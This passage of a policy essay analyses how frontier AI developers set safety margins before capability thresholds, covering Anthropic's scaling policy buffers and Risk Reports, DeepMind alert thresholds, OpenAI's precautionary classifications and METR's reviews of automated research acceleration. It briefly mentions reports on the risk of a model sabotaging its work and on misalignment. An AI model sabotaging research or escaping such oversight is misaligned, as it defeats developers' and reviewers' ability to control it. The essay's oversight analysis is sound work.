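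A fixed margin for all developers would have a different fault, since it would fail more often for those whose prediction errors vary more. It therefore makes sense for the Code to leave the width of the margin open. The Code's lack of a target probability is harder to defend, because a regulator could set one and have each developer calculate its margin from its own record of prediction errors.

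### Tests set below the threshold

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set safeguards for each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. To avoid reaching a level unnoticed, Anthropic planned to design its tests with a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so switching to a method that needs half the computing power for the same result doubles the effective compute of a training run of the same size.

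Anthropic planned to test its models at least every time effective compute quadrupled. Effective compute could therefore grow fourfold between a passed test and the next one, which left only a factor of 1.5 of the sixfold margin to cover everything else.

Effective compute doesn't translate directly into task length, but a rough conversion shows how much protection the sixfold buffer gave. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth a year to illustrate ordinary progress. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes almost ten months. If task length doubles every seven months, the buffer equals 1.4 doublings. With the five errors in the running example, a margin of that size would fail about 6 percent of the time, even with no growth between tests.

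Anthropic also had trouble showing that its buffer existed. Looking back on the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) says it hadn't explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the number and instead required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and to informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect the model's capabilities.

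Google DeepMind's history is similar. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, the company aimed to test its models for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 revision replaced these figures with an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests.

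An alert threshold is a better idea than a fixed factor, because it depends on how fast models improve. If capability grows by r doublings a year and the next test is h years away, the developer should raise the alert when

current capability > L − m − r × h

Here m is the margin for errors in predicting the next model. Outsiders can't check that a developer's alert will come in time unless the developer publishes r, h and m.

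### Growth between assessments

The October 2024 policy also replaced Anthropic's schedule of a full assessment every three months with a requirement to run one after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements made after training. According to Anthropic, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. Its latest assessment under the old policy was three days late because the teams were improving their elicitation.

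The longer interval is worthwhile only if better testing gains more than the extra delay loses. Three additional months lose 0.4 doublings if the doubling time is seven months, and 0.75 if it is four. More thorough testing can easily gain that much, since AISI gained 2.8 doublings on its hacking tasks just by raising the token budget. The change was probably reasonable in 2024, but the extra delay loses more as progress speeds up.

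The table shows how six months of growth changes the 3.59-doubling margin in the running example. It assumes safeguards good enough for 16-hour tasks and leaves out the elicitation gap. The doubling times come from the long-run trend, a more recent estimate, and METR's estimate for models since 2024.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Failure probability if the developer ignores growth | Longest task length allowed today if it includes growth |
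|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.9 doublings (factor 1.8) | 0.3% | 44 minutes |
| 4 months | 1.5 (factor 2.8) | 1.2% | 28 minutes |
| 89 days | 2.1 (factor 4.1) | 4.4% | 19 minutes |

Without growth, the failure probability would be 0.1 percent and the longest acceptable task length would be 80 minutes. At the fastest growth rate, a developer that didn't account for growth would have a failure probability 44 times its target.

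These figures apply to a developer's newest model, even if only its own staff can use it. A model already on the market doesn't follow the trend, which comes from replacing old models with new ones. It can still improve through better tools and larger computing budgets, but the reassessment interval matters most for its successors.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before the next report appears, the latest one may describe models from seven months earlier. With a four-month doubling time, that is 1.75 doublings of growth.

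Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that it uses only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (harmful goals of the model's own) or from automated research. A large jump in capability should therefore lead to a new analysis, but a series of small steps might not, since the policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number.

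A trigger based on effective compute adjusts to the pace of progress, unlike a fixed date. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute quadruples in 7.6 months, so the old six-month rule would usually apply first. If progress doubled in Anthropic's sense, with two years of growth in one, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and quadruple in 3.8 months. The trigger's weakness is that computing power is easy to count but the contribution from better algorithms has to be estimated. A developer that counted only computing power could miss most of an acceleration.

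METR investigated Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks in 2026 and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

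### Safeguards for capabilities that nobody can rule out

A developer can also add safeguards before it knows whether a model needs them. OpenAI calls for stronger safeguards at two capability levels, High and Critical. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

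In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but found that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had earlier committed to do for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

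This approach takes uncertainty into account without a formula. When tests are poor or results scatter widely, a developer can rule out less, so it adds safeguards sooner. A fixed buffer in effective compute stays the same however bad the tests are. The developer also has a reason to improve its tests, because better evidence might let it avoid unnecessary safeguards.

However, "cannot rule out" could refer to different probability thresholds. In the running example, the margin is 2.16 doublings if a developer considers a capability ruled out when its probability is below 1 percent, and 1.24 doublings if the threshold is 10 percent. Two companies could therefore use the same words but start protecting their models 0.9 doublings apart, and outsiders could not tell which was stricter.

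The approach also works only if stronger safeguards are ready. OpenAI went from its first High classification in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in a little under seven months. That interval shows how little time a developer may have to build the next set of safeguards, although it doesn't measure how long the capability took to develop, because the High classification was a precaution. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer can only restrict the model or delay it.

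### Judgement without a stated margin

Since version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic has relied mainly on written argument. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that, for example, small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic describes its evidence, assesses the remaining risk for each danger and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the reports. The policy does not set a minimum distance between a model and a threshold, a maximum acceptable probability of crossing one, or a margin calculated from Anthropic's past forecast errors.

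Anthropic gives several reasons for preferring judgement to numbers. Methods can become outdated as research advances, and tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or give warnings far too early. When Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, it considered the science of evaluation too immature to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. It had also found lists of required safeguards too rigid for future models.

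Critics object that outsiders then have to trust the company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regards flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to respond to an obviously risky model even if it is technically below the threshold, but he wants them to honour thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count.

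Anthropic's changelog gives this worry some support. Three of the four revisions between April and July 2026 altered or clarified a threshold, and two of those three concerned the threshold for automated research. The company's explanations are plausible. One change settled how to treat a case in which AI tools speed up research while other factors slow it down by the same amount. But a margin is measured from a limit, so if the limit changes every few months, it is hard to tell whether the margin has grown or shrunk.

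Not knowing the right buffer is a reason to make it wider and report the uncertainty, as the predictive margin does, so the immaturity of the science doesn't justify leaving out the number. Anthropic probably gave up little protection when it dropped a factor of six, because that factor looks too small. The greater loss was that outsiders could no longer compare a stated margin with the results.

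In 2024, Anthropic judged the lack of confident predictions to be a minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its misalignment analysis, the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, which is when a smooth trend gives the least protection.

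### How each form handles bias, variance and the target

Each form of margin in use supplies only part of what the calculation needs:

| Form of margin | Bias | Variance | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning tests | Covered only if the fixed factor happens to be large enough | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reassessment after growth or time | Limits growth between tests, but doesn't correct forecasts | Not stated | Not stated |
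| Safeguards when a capability can't be ruled out | Not stated | Weaker evidence triggers safeguards sooner | Implied, but without a number |
| Judgement | Discussed in words, if at all | Discussed in words, if at all | A "strong argument" or a "low" risk |
| EU Code | Developers have to consider past accuracy | Developers have to consider uncertainty | Each developer sets its own |

The forms also work better together. An early-warning test has little use without a schedule for repeating it, and a precautionary rule can determine what happens when the result is unclear. The precautionary rule is the most useful form while records are short, because it doesn't require an estimate of σ. It would be more useful if the developer stated the probability at which it regards a capability as ruled out.

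### What independent reviewers found

When a developer relies on judgement, reviewers can at least ask whether they would have judged the same way. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had therefore based its decision about the model's capability mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

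Sixteen people judging the same model are not sixteen independent observations, and, as with expert forecasts, asking more people can't remove the errors they share. People may also be poor at judging how much a tool speeds up their work. According to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model later reported being about 12 times as productive on average, while METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled. The two figures measure different things, and faster work on one task need not speed up a whole project, so survey answers can't replace a measurement of progress.

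The next Risk Report, published in mid-August 2026, covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. Anthropic had defined its threshold for automated research partly as a doubling of the rate of progress over the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The doubling also has to be plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic didn't believe its models had reached this threshold and invited METR to examine the claim.

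METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The disagreement over the threshold shows that a warning threshold can fail by being so hard to measure that people disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

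METR's figures also show how close Anthropic had come to the threshold. Its models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we assume a roughly lognormal distribution, there was close to a 40 percent chance that the rate had at least doubled. This covers only one condition of the threshold, and it includes models that Anthropic finished after July. Even so, a developer using any safety margin would want that probability to be far lower before concluding that it was below the threshold.

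In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anyone who measured progress only from released models would have overestimated the distance to the threshold.

Outsiders can check METR's reasoning only in part, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version. Anthropic had the right to remove it, and METR was free to disclose the removal. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI, but most of the reasoning behind this number is missing. Some secrecy is justified, because details of how a company trains its models are commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. But it means that readers have to trust METR, which doesn't sell the models, instead of Anthropic.

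Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's own judgement on the disputed question therefore determines whether anyone else has to check it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, can also ask for a review, and Anthropic invited METR's review although it didn't have to.

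Reviews also take time: the July models were 113 days old when METR's review appeared. With a doubling time of four months, the newest models would have been about 0.9 doublings ahead by then. Such a review helps find errors in the developer's method, but the developer can't rely on it to detect growth in time.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, that went unnoticed for eleven months. The company then retroactively changed its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, although the rating remained no higher than "low". The gap lowered the capability limit L without changing what the models could do, so for most of a year L was lower than Anthropic thought.

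### A margin from the developer's own errors

The EU's timeline estimates could become the start of an error log, because a developer has to write them down before it knows the outcome. Suppose a developer expects to reach the next tier in twelve months and gets there in eight. If task length doubles every four months, its model was one doubling more capable than forecast:

prediction error ≈ months early / doubling time in months

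With a seven-month doubling time, the same forecast error is only 0.6 doublings, so the developer has to record which doubling time it used. It also has to keep the tier's definition fixed until the forecast date. A company that reaches one new tier a year would need five years to collect five forecast errors this way.

Forecasts of test results would build up a record much faster, and Anthropic already makes some. The data it gave METR included forecasts of a future model's metrics. Commenting on METR's findings, Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate of about 2. A single miss is too few to form a record, but this one is positive, like all five errors in the running example.

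A developer may not want to publish forecasts for unreleased models. After testing each model, it could instead publish the error in its forecast, measured in doublings, with the date of the forecast and how far in advance it was made. Outsiders could then calculate b̂ and s without learning how the developer trains its models. The AI Office could ask for the same list as part of the "details of the safety margins" that developers already have to report.
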